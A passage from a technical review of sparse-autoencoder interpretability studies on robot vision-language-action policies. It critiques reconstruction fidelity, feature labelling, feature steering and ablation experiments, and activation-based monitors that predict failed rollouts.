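An SAE can also fail on activations unlike those in its training data. X-VLA's layer-0 SAE for LIBERO had an $R^2$ of 0.99 on LIBERO but only 0.34 on the simulated WidowX arm. By the middle of the network, the WidowX score was zero or lower. A milder version of this problem can arise during a rollout. Grant and colleagues trained the SAEs in their main comparison only on successful rollouts, so if a reconstruction error pushes the arm off course, the SAE has to reconstruct activations from situations that may not be in its training data.

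Vision-language models that don't control robots can fail in the same way. In *Line of Sight* (2025), rebuilding the image tokens with SAEs lowered accuracy on visual questions only slightly, but rebuilding all tokens lowered it to nearly chance. The researchers suspect that the multiple-choice questions were too different from the captions and simple instructions in the SAEs' training data.

### How many features the robot needs

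Grant and colleagues varied $k$ to see whether the limit of 64 active features caused their results. They ran π0.5 with SAEs at expert layers 5 and 11, with 30 rollouts for each combination of suite, layer and $k$.

| Suite | Unmodified | Per-token, $k=32$ | Per-token, $k=128$ | Mean-pooled, both values of $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 93% | 34 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 9 of 120 |
| Object | 87% | 32 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 1 of 120 |
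| Spatial | 80% | 24 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 3 of 120 |
| Long | 83% to 90% | 19 of 60 | 44 of 60 | 0 of 120 |

The robot succeeded in 45% of the per-token rollouts with 32 active features and in 85% with 128. The 85% rate was close to the unmodified policy's, although the robot still did worse than that policy on Long. A larger $k$ gives a more faithful reconstruction, but researchers then have more features to interpret at every token.

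Adding more features did not make mean pooling work, as expected if the averaging itself removes the necessary information. The result also held when the researchers trained with three different random seeds or used only a quarter of the training data.

In a larger comparison on the Long suite, π0.5 succeeded in 1,748 of 2,500 rollouts with per-token SAEs and in 9 with mean-pooled ones. These results are less precise than the number of rollouts suggests. The earlier manuscript breaks them down by task, with 250 rollouts each. Compared with the unmodified policy, the per-token SAE lowered the number of successes from 198 to 103 on one task and raised it from 151 to 248 on another. But across these two conditions, 11 task counts aren't near 0 or 250, and all 11 are within three of 100, 150 or 200. This pattern would be expected if each task had only five starting layouts, each with 50 nearly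 identical runs. The gap between 1,748 and 9 is too large to be an accident of the layouts, but the apparent improvement on one task could be.

### Making neighbouring moments look alike

A robot's situation changes gradually, so an SAE might learn better features if training encouraged similar codes at neighbouring moments. Grant and colleagues tested this with a temporal-contrastive SAE, following a recipe by Bhalla and colleagues. It works on individual tokens and adds this term to the reconstruction loss:

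$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\ln\sum_{j} e^{s(u_i,\,v_j)} - s(u_i, v_i)\Big)$$

$s$ is the cosine similarity between two codes. For each of the $N$ examples in a batch, $u_i$ is a token's code at one time step and $v_i$ is the code at the same token position one step earlier. The sum over $j$ also includes the earlier codes of the other examples. The loss is low when a token's code is more similar to its own earlier code than to those of the other examples. The full version adds the same term with the two time steps swapped.

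| Model | Error, per-token | Error, temporal | Success, per-token | Success, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 81.3% | 71.5% |
| X-VLA | 0.008 | 0.015 | 50.6% | 23.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.002 | 0.108 | 67.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.072 | 0.342 | 80.1% | 46.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 80.0% | 76.2% |

The variant did worse than the ordinary per-token SAE on all five models. Grant and colleagues attribute this to the codes becoming too similar. In layer 8 of π0.5's expert, the average cosine between neighbouring codes rose from 0.857 to 0.997. Neighbouring moments already shared most of their active features, so training could satisfy the new term by making the strengths of those features almost equal. The researchers argue that this removes information about the phase of the movement.

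This may be right for π0.5, but it can't explain the result for OpenVLA-OFT, where the cosine reached only 0.717. The reconstruction error for that model rose almost fivefold, probably because the researchers had much less training data for it. The error also rose sharply in SmolVLA, where the temporal SAE did more harm than setting the MLP output to zero. Grant and colleagues used the recipe's default weight for the new term on every model, so a smaller weight might work better.

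### Two ways of returning the result to the model

After an SAE has processed an activation, researchers have to put the result back into the network. With replacement, they discard the original activation and use the reconstruction:

$$h \leftarrow \hat h$$

With residual write-back, they keep the original and add only the effect of changing the features from $z$ to $z'$:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$$

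In the earlier example, the SAE rebuilt (3.2, 0.4) as (3.2, 0). If a researcher halves the active feature, replacement gives (1.6, 0) and residual write-back gives (1.6, 0.4). Residual write-back is better for studying a particular feature because it doesn't also introduce the reconstruction error. But if the researcher changes nothing, $z'$ equals $z$ and the formula returns the original activation, so the robot behaves normally however bad the SAE is.

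A study can use both methods for their separate purposes. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* uses replacement to test fidelity, and its model page on Hugging Face, *event sae openpi libero* by mr-cabbage, describes a "residual-preserving intervention" for the later analysis.

Grant and colleagues compared the two write-backs for mean-pooled SAEs, using one combination of layer and task set per model.

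| Model | Replacement | Residual write-back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 2.0% | 82.0% |
| X-VLA | 3.3% | 100.0% |

The researchers don't say what edit they made to the features. If they made none, residual write-back left the policy unchanged, and the last column contains only its normal success rates. The success rates for GR00T N1.5 and X-VLA are close to normal. OpenVLA-OFT's is well below its average, which suggests that something did change, but the researchers don't give the unmodified rate for that comparison. Without knowing the edit, we can't conclude that residual write-back makes mean-pooled SAEs faithful.

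Grant and colleagues also state that the choice of write-back makes no difference for per-token SAEs, because these involve no pooling. This contradicts their own formula, since only replacement introduces the per-token reconstruction error. With 32 active features, replacement roughly halved π0.5's success, whereas residual write-back without an edit would have had no effect.

The comparison also casts doubt on the claim that X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 tolerate pooling. Mean-pooled SAEs reached only 3.3% and 2.0% under replacement in this comparison, but averaged 80.4% and 82.6% over all layers. Either the layers compared here were unusually bad, or the averages come from runs with residual write-back. The paper doesn't make clear which, because its introduction and results section contradict each other on whether pooling in these two models requires residual write-back. If the averages come from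 residual write-back, comparing them with per-token replacement would be unfair, and X-VLA's apparent preference for pooling could be an artefact.

### When actions are discrete tokens

Even without pooling, SAE reconstructions made the original OpenVLA fail at every layer except the last. For each number in an action, the model takes the highest-scoring of its 256 bins, so a small change in the scores can cause a large change in the output. Suppose bin 128 has a score of 5.0 and bin 160 a score of 4.9. If a reconstruction error lowers the first score by 0.2, the output jumps by 32 bins, an eighth of the range. In a regression model, an equally small error would usually change the output only slightly.

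The jump can then spread to the action's remaining tokens. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* gives a similar explanation for its OpenVLA results, adding that the effects of shifted bins compound as the robot moves and receives new images. The last layer is safer because no later layers can amplify the error. All the OpenVLA SAEs from that study that mr-cabbage released in *event sae openvla libero* are for layer 31, the last layer.

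An error that leaves the highest-scoring bin unchanged has no effect on a discrete output, so discrete outputs aren't always more fragile. A shift to the neighbouring bin changes the movement by less than half a percent of the range. The failure therefore requires larger jumps or many small errors in the same direction.

OpenVLA-OFT has the same underlying language model as OpenVLA but outputs continuous values instead of discrete bins, and its per-token SAEs preserved most of its success. However, an SAE also has fewer chances to introduce errors in OpenVLA-OFT, which produces eight actions in a single pass, while OpenVLA needs 56 successive predictions. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of discrete bins from the effect of repeated passes.

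### Supplying an instruction through a reconstruction

Even if the robot succeeds with a reconstruction in place, the SAE may have lost information that the task didn't require. Grant and colleagues therefore combined SAEs with their goal-steering experiment, in which they supply a task by editing the backbone and use only filler words as the instruction.

In π0.5, the researchers built the steering direction from 32 features of a per-token SAE at backbone layer 5. The robot completed the chosen task in 64 of 150 rollouts, compared with 74 using the full direction. The 32 features therefore captured most of the useful signal, and the difference could be due to chance. They couldn't run this test on SmolVLA because its MLP-only SAEs don't capture the instruction in the early layers.

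For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the researchers rebuilt the backbone's activations with a sparse autoencoder and then added the per-position gap, which is the average difference at each position between activations under the true instruction and under the filler. The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task.

| Condition | X-VLA, layer 0 | X-VLA, layer 2 | GR00T N1.5, layer 2 | GR00T N1.5, layer 6 |
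|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, no SAE | 50 of 90 | 48 of 90 | 94 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Gap, per-token SAE | 54 of 90 | 46 of 90 | 66 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Averaged gap, no SAE | 14 of 90 | 10 of 90 | 9 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Gap, mean-pooled SAE | 13 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 8 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Averaged gap, mean-pooled SAE | 2 of 90 | 3 of 90 | 4 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Random edit of the same size | 3 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

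At layer 0 of X-VLA, steering through a per-token SAE worked as well (54 of 90) as steering without an SAE. With a mean-pooled SAE and an averaged gap, steering worked no better than a random edit (2 of 90). Grant and colleagues conclude that the instruction signal requires a per-token SAE, although they found that X-VLA's action-generating layers tolerate pooling.

The clearest evidence for this comes from the condition with an averaged gap and no SAE. The rest of the activation was intact, yet successes fell from 50 to 14, so much of the instruction signal must lie in the differences between positions. The mean-pooled SAE causes additional damage that may be unrelated to language. In X-VLA, the edited positions include the image tokens, so averaging them also removes information about where things are in the scene. Even when the researchers added the full gap afterwards, the robot succeeded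 only 13 times.

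## What single features represent and what changing them does

An SAE doesn't label the directions it finds, so researchers have to work out what each feature represents, then change it to see whether the robot reacts as expected from its label. Labelling is harder than in language models, where the text that activates a feature often suggests its meaning. In a robot policy, a feature may stay active for dozens of steps while the camera image, the arm's position and the stage of the task all change together, making it hard to tell which of these the feature represents.

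### Where the labels come from

Grant and colleagues begin with a list of concepts, covering objects, movements and spatial relations. For each concept, they compare a feature's activation in tasks that involve the concept with its activation in tasks that don't. The score for feature $f$ is

$$\text{score}_f = d_f \times \text{freq}_f, \qquad d_f = \frac{\bar z_f^{\text{with}} - \bar z_f^{\text{without}}}{s_f}$$

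$\bar z_f$ is the feature's average activation and $s_f$ its standard deviation, so $d_f$ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, measured in standard deviations. The other factor, $\text{freq}_f$, is the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 the SAE keeps. The researchers matched features to 79 concepts across five models, using 100 to 200 episodes per concept.

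The weighting filters out features that are too rarely active to have much influence, but it may also favour broad features over specific ones. Suppose the data contain ten tasks in equal shares, and only one involves a stove. A feature that responds only to the stove is active in at most 10% of samples, so even a difference of three standard deviations gives it a score of no more than 0.3. A feature active in 80% of samples scores 0.4 with a difference of only half a standard deviation. This could be one reason why some of the labelled features turned out to encode general movements when Grant and colleagues removed them.

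Comparing tasks also can't show whether a feature represents an object or its location. Grant and colleagues point out that the two vary together in the training data, so a "stove" feature could equally represent the part of the table where the stove stands.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, by Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, starts from the robot's movement. The researchers reduce the gripper's path to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, match it to within a fixed error. This leaves about four to seven points per rollout. They then group each task's points by camera image, robot state and progress, and keep as events the groups that occur in at least half of the rollouts. These events include approaches, grasps and releases. The SAE plays no part in finding them, so they can be used to judge its features independently.

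To score a feature, the researchers look at its activations from five steps before an event to five steps after it. They compare these with three templates, a brief pulse, a step up and a step down:

$$s = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5}\tilde q(\delta)\, z_{t+\delta}\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the time of the event, and $\tilde q$ is the template after subtracting its average and scaling it to length 1. With a window of five steps, the step-up template (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1) becomes roughly (−0.55, −0.55, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37). A feature with strengths 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 scores 3.3, while a feature with a steady strength of 3 scores 0, although it is more active on average. The method finds only events that are visible in the gripper's path, so it would miss an object that slips while the arm keeps moving as before.

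Swann and colleagues sort features by how often and for how long each one is active, rather than by concept or event. They do this to separate features that apply across tasks from those tied to a few demonstrations.

### General and memorised features

They describe each feature with four metrics:

- Episode coverage, $c$, is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at all.
- Onset count, $\bar o$, is the average number of times it switches on in those episodes.
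- Relative run length, $\bar r$, is the average length of an uninterrupted active stretch, as a share of the episode.
- Mean activation, $\bar a$, is its average strength while it is active.

A feature for grasping should switch on briefly in most episodes, and twice as often when the robot has to move two objects. A feature for one particular scene should stay on for most of the time in a few episodes and be inactive in the others. Swann and colleagues call the first type of feature general and the second memorised.

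They inspected features by eye alongside the camera images, left out the ambiguous ones and labelled 15 as general and 15 as memorised. With these 30 examples, they trained a classifier that estimates the probability that a feature is general:

$$P(\text{general}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = b + w_c\,c + w_o\,\bar o + w_r\,\bar r + w_a\,\bar a$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and each metric has its own weight, such as $w_c$ for coverage. The first formula turns the sum $s$ into a probability. The researchers trained one classifier for LIBERO and another for DROID, and also used the LIBERO one for OpenVLA. The table covers four layers of π0.5's backbone and five layers of OpenVLA.

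| Model and data | Active features | General | Judged memorised | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% | LIBERO |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% | DROID |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% | LIBERO |

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data produce more general features. Their sample of 2,000 DROID episodes has 1,545 tasks, compared with 40 in the LIBERO data.

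### Why the shares are hard to compare

The two classifiers apply different standards. One of the paper's own examples, feature F1939 in π0.5's LIBERO model, makes the difference visible. It is active in 73% of episodes, always once and near the start, and seems to represent the arm's home position. Its metrics are $\bar o = 1.00$, $c = 0.732$, $\bar a = 0.037$ and $\bar r = 0.127$. With the published coefficients, the two classifiers give:

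| Classifier | $b$ | $w_o$ | $w_c$ | $w_a$ | $w_r$ | Sum $s$ for F1939 | P(general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | −4.20 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 0.52 | −0.36 | −1.02 | 0.27 |
| DROID | −1.78 | 0.74 | 2.36 | 0.35 | −1.04 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

A feature with the same numbers counts as memorised under one classifier and as general under the other. Only the LIBERO result is in the paper. The LIBERO classifier can't count a feature this weak as general if it switches on once per episode, even in every episode of every task, because its sum would still be about −0.5. Part of the gap between 97.4% and 89.2% may therefore come from the difference between the classifiers. Running both classifiers on both sets of features would show how much.

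The classifiers' high accuracy is only weak evidence that they are reliable. In tests on features held out of training one at a time, the LIBERO classifier was right for all 30 examples and the DROID classifier for 29. The classifiers were largely recovering the rule behind the labels, because the researchers had consulted the same metrics the classifiers use when labelling the examples, and had excluded the difficult cases.

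"Memorised" is also a strong word for what the metrics measure. In the DROID model, feature F1381 is active when the robot grasps a metal, glass, paper or plastic lid. It was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instruction mentions a lid, and in 336 others, some of which involve opening a pot. The classifier labels it memorised because it is active in only 22.6% of episodes and stays on throughout them. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts general features for this reason. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which adopts the four metrics, describes memorised features more neutrally as "meaningful but highly specific patterns". It also divides general features into reactive features, which describe the current situation, and predictive features, which provide evidence about later states or actions.

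Swann and colleagues averaged all of the backbone's tokens at each time step, which may have increased the number of scene-specific features they found. Most of these tokens are image patches, so differences between scenes could dominate the average. One of the four π0.5 layers they counted is also the last layer of the backbone, whose output never reaches the action expert, so its features can't affect the robot.

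The paper names an OpenVLA version fine-tuned on the Spatial suite, but the activations come from the Goal suite, which the paper describes as matching the model's training data. If the researchers used the named version, the 99.6% comes from a model running on tasks it wasn't fine-tuned for.

Knowledge insulation, a training method that keeps the action expert's errors from altering the backbone, seemed to preserve general features. As ordinary fine-tuning on DROID went on, features were active in fewer episodes and for longer stretches, and both trends reversed in the insulated model. The effect was small, with a median probability of being general of 0.179 to 0.190 at four stages of ordinary fine-tuning and 0.206 with insulation, and Swann and colleagues call for a more rigorous test. Both π0.5 versions in the table above were trained with insulation, so it can't explain the difference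 between LIBERO and DROID, and the classifier still labelled 97.4% of the LIBERO features as memorised.

### Removing, scaling and adding

Labels based on when a feature is active are correlations, and an experiment has to change the feature to test them. Grant and colleagues and Jin and colleagues multiply the strengths of a chosen set of features $F$ by a factor $\alpha$ and add only the resulting change to the activation:

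$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{f\in F} z_f\, v_f$$

Here $z_f$ is the feature's current strength and $v_f$ is its direction in the decoder. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature, which is called ablation. Values between 0 and 1 weaken it, 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it.

Scaling can't switch on an inactive feature. The SAE sets all but the strongest features to zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. In the example from the previous section, the directions were (1, 0) for reaching, (0, 1) for lifting and (0.6, 0.8) for closing the gripper. For the activation (3.2, 0.4), the SAE kept only reaching, with a strength of 3.2. Removing reaching gives (0, 0.4), and doubling it gives (6.4, 0.4). Multiplying the gripper feature by 100 leaves the activation at (3.2, 0.4).

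To introduce a feature that is absent, researchers have to add its direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_f$$

Adding the gripper direction with $\alpha = 5$ gives (6.2, 4.4). Swann and colleagues steer this way. The edit has the same size at every moment, whether or not the feature would normally be active, so it can cause behaviour at the wrong time. Scaling has an effect only when the feature is already active, which makes it gentler but also better at exaggerating or suppressing a behaviour than at starting one.

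Neither operation inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the network, so Swann and colleagues' averaged SAEs may still provide useful directions, even though the robot fails when an averaged reconstruction replaces π0.5's action tokens.

### Hovering above the object and skipping the grasp

Swann and colleagues judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features to be interpretable, meaning that their activity consistently matched a recognisable event or visual state. The clearest general features follow the stages of a manipulation task:

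| Feature | Training data | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| F128 | LIBERO | the gripper is above the object, before the grasp |
| F1129 | LIBERO | at each grasp and each placement |
| F1902 | LIBERO | while the arm carries the object, rising towards the goal |
| F445 | LIBERO | near the end, as the arm approaches the final goal |
| F158 | DROID | at transitions between stages, 16 times in an episode with eight bottles |
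| F586 | DROID | during pinch grasps of thin objects, about half as strong for wide ones |

The researchers steered two of these features, F128 and F1902, in simulation on three tasks each. They added each feature's direction to every backbone token at layer 5 from the tenth time step onwards. The policy received new images after every five actions, so it had many chances to correct itself.

With F128 added, the robot approached the right object but hovered above it without picking it up. This happened when the task was to move a bowl from a drawer to a plate, turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, or put a can of soup in a basket. With F1902 added, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to where the object belonged. It did this in the tasks with the bowl, a mug and the soup, and in the soup task it pushed the basket out of the way.

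The F1902 result is more informative because many kinds of interference could stop a robot from descending, but few would make it complete the second half of a task without the first. The same direction also sent the robot to different destinations in different tasks, so it seems to represent a stage of the task while the rest of the network supplies the destination. But the plates and the basket were in their usual places, so the robot could have found them by sight or gone to stored positions.

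Both results come from three tasks, and Swann and colleagues do not say how many rollouts they ran. They also do not report steering in a random direction of the same size as a control for these two features. Such a control would be useful because random SAE directions also displaced the gripper in a separate test, most in the first layer of the action expert. Many other features looked just as clear but had little or unpredictable effect when steered. Steering memorised features sometimes pushed the robot in a particular direction and sometimes seemed to reproduce a memorised movement.

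The first version of the paper, from March 2026, had no tests on a physical robot. Grant and colleagues cite a later version from the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, which used features of π0.5 to steer the choice of object under an empty prompt on a real arm in the DROID setup. Choosing an object is a harder test than hovering because the features have to supply information missing from the prompt. The test resembles the goal-steering experiments in simulation, where edits to the backbone selected a task without an instruction.

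### Suppressing features that respond to events

Jin and colleagues tested their labels by ablation, removing one feature at a time and running five rollouts per LIBERO task. They selected features using three rankings, based on how well a feature's activity matched events, its average activity near events and its average activity over the whole task. As a control, they removed random features that were active in at least one rollout but not selected by any ranking. The table shows average success, with ranges across four layers for each part of π0.5.

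| Model and part | Unmodified | Best match to events | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, backbone | 97% | 94% to 96% | 95% to 97% | 94% to 97% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0% to 15% | 0% | 0% | 73% to 96% |

The OpenVLA result is the best evidence that event-based labels identify something useful. Removing an active feature changes the activation more than removing a less active one, so a random control alone can't separate the effect of what a feature represents from the effect of the edit's size. But removing the features with the highest average activity did less damage than removing those that matched events, even though it should usually be the larger edit. The two rankings overlapped by only 5% in this model.

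In π0.5's action expert, removing nearly any highly ranked feature reduced success to almost nothing, whichever ranking had selected it. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the expert is sensitive to edits in general, not that these features represent particular events. In both models, removing features chosen for one task did nearly as much harm on another task, so the features probably belong to computations that many tasks share. For the expert, the size of the edit remains a plausible explanation for the harm. The researchers test this separately by making equally large edits along directions that don't come from the SAE.

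Single features in π0.5's backbone hardly mattered, but groups did. Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active features at once. At layer 16 this had almost no effect, while at layer 0 it lowered success on every suite:

| Suite | Unmodified | 16 features removed at layer 0 | Empty instruction, from Grant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97.8% | 8.0% | 5.8% |
| Object | 98.8% | 53.3% | 31.6% |
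| Spatial | 98.0% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Long | 92.8% | 77.3% | 56.6% |

The suites rank in the same order as in the experiments with an empty instruction. Removing these features may mainly destroy information about the instruction, which would fit the finding that edits to the instruction work best in the backbone's early layers. Jin and colleagues attribute the weakening effect to the architecture, in which a change at a late backbone layer reaches fewer layers of the expert. Both explanations could be true, but the researchers didn't test what information was lost.

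### Changing how the robot moves

Ablation mostly shows which features a policy needs. Jin and colleagues also amplified features in the action expert to see whether they could adjust a movement without making the task fail. They tested three features from their rankings and three random ones on each of two bowl-placing tasks. Multiplying feature 948 by 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher on average in one task, and amplifying feature 846 made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher in the other. The robot completed the task in all 50 of these rollouts.

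This is more convincing evidence of control than a failed task, because damage to the network rarely makes the arm lift an object higher and still place it successfully. But feature 948 came from the random sample, so the ranking wasn't necessary to find it. The researchers also selected both features after seeing the screening results, so new rollouts would give a fairer estimate of the effect. Suppression was much harder to control. On the Long suite, success jumped from near zero to normal within a narrow range of $\alpha$, so a small error in $\alpha$ could make the arm unstable.

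On a physical Mobile ALOHA arm, π0.5 had to approach whichever chips the instruction named, red or yellow. Jin and colleagues swapped the two colours' positions between trials so that the robot couldn't succeed by repeating one path. Suppressing selected features in the last expert layer left the gripper farther from the named chips, while the effects in earlier layers were noisier. The greater distance shows that the features influence the approach, but general disruption would also increase it. To show control over colour, an edit would have to send the arm to the other chips, and the researchers describe reliable control of this kind as future work.

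### Steering without an SAE trained on the policy

The network's own neurons provide a ready-made alternative to SAE features. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used those in each layer's MLP, also called the feed-forward network (FFN). Its output is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, u_i$$

The number $m_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and the value vector $u_i$ is the fixed direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Comparing $u_i$ with the vectors of all words in the vocabulary shows which words the neuron promotes most. Researchers can then take neurons that promote words such as "up" and "high", fix their activity at a chosen level, and watch how the robot moves. The method needs no further training data, which is useful in robotics because data are scarce. However,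 a concept spread over many neurons is harder to isolate this way than with an SAE.

Häon and colleagues report that fine-tuning repurposed less than 25% of the neurons for predicting actions, and that many of the others still had recognisable meanings. They steered OpenVLA and a π0 model in simulation and also tested the method on a physical UR5 arm. According to Grant and colleagues' summary of the results, steering changed the speed and height of the movement.

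The method worked less well in a later test by Jin and colleagues, who applied it to the chip task using six directions for red words, such as "crimson", and six for yellow ones, such as "golden". Over ten rollouts per condition, the arm's bias toward a colour overlapped with its bias under random vectors, while naming the colour in the instruction worked much better. A neuron that promotes the word "red" may help the backbone represent text without influencing where the expert moves the arm. The original tests of speed and height may have gone better because these are closer to quantities that the network has to output.

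An SAE can also be trained on other data. Khan and colleagues (2025) studied Magma, a model that handles images, text and robot actions. According to Grant and colleagues, the SAE in that study was trained on text but still provided directions that steered the gripper. Jin and colleagues add that these directions came from pairs of inputs that differed only in the intended action. For example, one input might call for opening the gripper and the other for closing it. Averaging the difference between the two sets of activations gives a steering direction even without an SAE, so showing that the SAE helps requires comparing this plain difference with the version built from SAE features.

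COAST, by Miao and colleagues (2026), doesn't look for individual features at all. The name stands for contrastive conceptor activation steering. A conceptor is a matrix that preserves the directions in which a set of activations is strong and shrinks the others. In its standard form, it multiplies the part of an activation along each principal direction by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \gamma^{-2}}$$

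where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared activation along that direction and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 1$, a direction with $\sigma^2 = 9$ keeps 90% of its strength and one with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ keeps 20%. According to Grant and colleagues, COAST moves one layer's activations towards a subspace of successful rollouts, which raised success in π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5. They also list tests on a real DROID arm. An edit that improves success can't simply be damaging the network. It offers less of an explanation than a single feature would, though, because the subspace may combine the object's position, the quality of the grasp and anything else that distinguishes successful runs.

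### Are the features properties of the policy?

Language model researchers have raised doubts about SAEs that also apply to robot policies. One concern is that the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations with different starting weights. In a large SAE for the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred. TopK SAEs, which Grant and colleagues and Swann and colleagues use, depended more on the starting weights than an older type did.

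Swann and colleagues ran a similar check on π0.5 and found that common features reappeared across SAEs with different starting weights. But the published comparison shows only the five strongest features in one episode. Strong features are probably the easiest to recover, so the comparison gives little evidence about the thousands of weaker ones that contribute to the 97.4% figure. If most of those changed with the starting weights, the share of memorised features might still be stable, but claims about individual features would be less reliable.

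An SAE can also find interpretable features in a network with random weights, as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* showed for language models. The problem could be worse for robots, because the wrist camera shows an object between the gripper's fingers at each grasp. Even random layers would produce similar activations at these moments, and an SAE might turn them into a "grasp" feature. Swann and colleagues partly addressed this by training an SAE on SigLIP, an image encoder that had never seen robot data. In the episode they show, the SigLIP features were active much more of the time and didn't follow the stages of the task. A copy of π0.5 with random weights would be a closer control, because SigLIP processes only images, while π0.5's backbone also receives the instruction and the robot's joint positions.

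It is also unclear whether SAEs improve on simpler methods. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested how well SAE features in the language model Gemma 2 identify answerable questions. Probes trained directly on the residual stream did better on the kinds of question they were trained on, and both methods were unreliable on other kinds. Studies of steering in language models disagree. AxBench (2025), a benchmark, reports that simple baselines outperform SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform those baselines. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports using ordinary feed-forward neurons, at least for finding interpretable directions.

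Swann and colleagues defend SAEs as a tool for exploration. They consider linear probes excellent when labels are available, but an SAE can reveal features that nobody thought to label. They also tried principal component analysis but couldn't interpret the results. This is a reasonable case for using SAEs to generate hypotheses. When researchers already know what they want to control, such as the height of a lift or the choice of a bowl, an SAE should be compared with a probe trained for that purpose. A fair comparison would test both on the same policy and tasks, with edits of equal size, and count how often the robot does what the label predicts.

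## Predicting failure from activations during a run

An operator can't watch every robot all the time, so it would help to have a monitor that warns of a failing rollout early enough for someone to stop or help the robot. The policy already computes its activations, so a monitor can use them with little extra computation. The linear probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues takes 0.026 milliseconds per reading, while a separate model that rates robot videos takes about 550 milliseconds on the same graphics card.

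A monitor calculates a score from the activations up to the current moment and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Good results are hard to interpret because failed rollouts often involve harder tasks, last longer or take place in more unusual scenes, and a monitor can perform well by detecting any of these differences.

### How to score a warning

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.65, and five rollouts go as follows:

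| Rollout | Outcome | Highest score | Alarm at step | Last step at which the robot could still recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failure | 0.9 | 120 | 200 |
| B | failure | 0.7 | 260 | 180 |
| C | failure | 0.4 | none | 220 |
| D | success | 0.6 | none | – |
| E | success | 0.2 | none | – |

The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots caught failures against false alarms. It equals the probability that a random failure has a higher score than a random success. Of the six failure-success pairs here, only C and D are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

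The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that trigger an alarm. In this example it is zero, and the monitor catches two of the three failures. A threshold of 0.3 would catch all three but also stop rollout D, raising the false-alarm rate to 50%.

Neither number measures warning time. The alarm in rollout A leaves 80 steps to help the robot, while the alarm in rollout B comes 80 steps too late.

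A monitor with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms if the steps it has to find are rare. If 20 of 1,000 steps come shortly before a failure, a monitor that flags 18 of them and 5% of the other 980 raises 67 alarms, and only 27% of those are correct. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a similar gap for probes trained to identify the steps before a failure in OpenVLA. The best AUROC was 0.972, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when many alarms are false, was only 0.352.

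### Progress that falls behind schedule

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their probe only on successful demonstrations. Its target is the share of the task that remains, which falls from 1 to 0 over a demonstration. If $\hat\zeta_t$ is the decoded share at step $t$ and $\mu$ is the average length of the demonstrations, the monitor's score is

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

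With $\mu = 100$, the robot should have 40% of the task left at step 60. If the probe decodes 70%, the score is 0.3 and the robot is behind schedule.

The researchers tested the progress probe on 600 simulated rollouts of π0.5, half of them failures, across six tasks. Judging each rollout by its highest score gave an AUROC of 0.909. SAFE, an earlier type of detector that also learns from failed rollouts, reached 0.930. But the progress probe's warnings often came late. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had caught 19% of the failures by the middle of the episode and 64% by the end.

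The formula also includes elapsed time, so even a useless probe could produce a high AUROC. If the probe always returned 0.5, a successful rollout that ended at step 110 would have a highest score of 0.6, while a failure that ran to step 300 would reach 2.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report how well a monitor based on rollout length alone would do.

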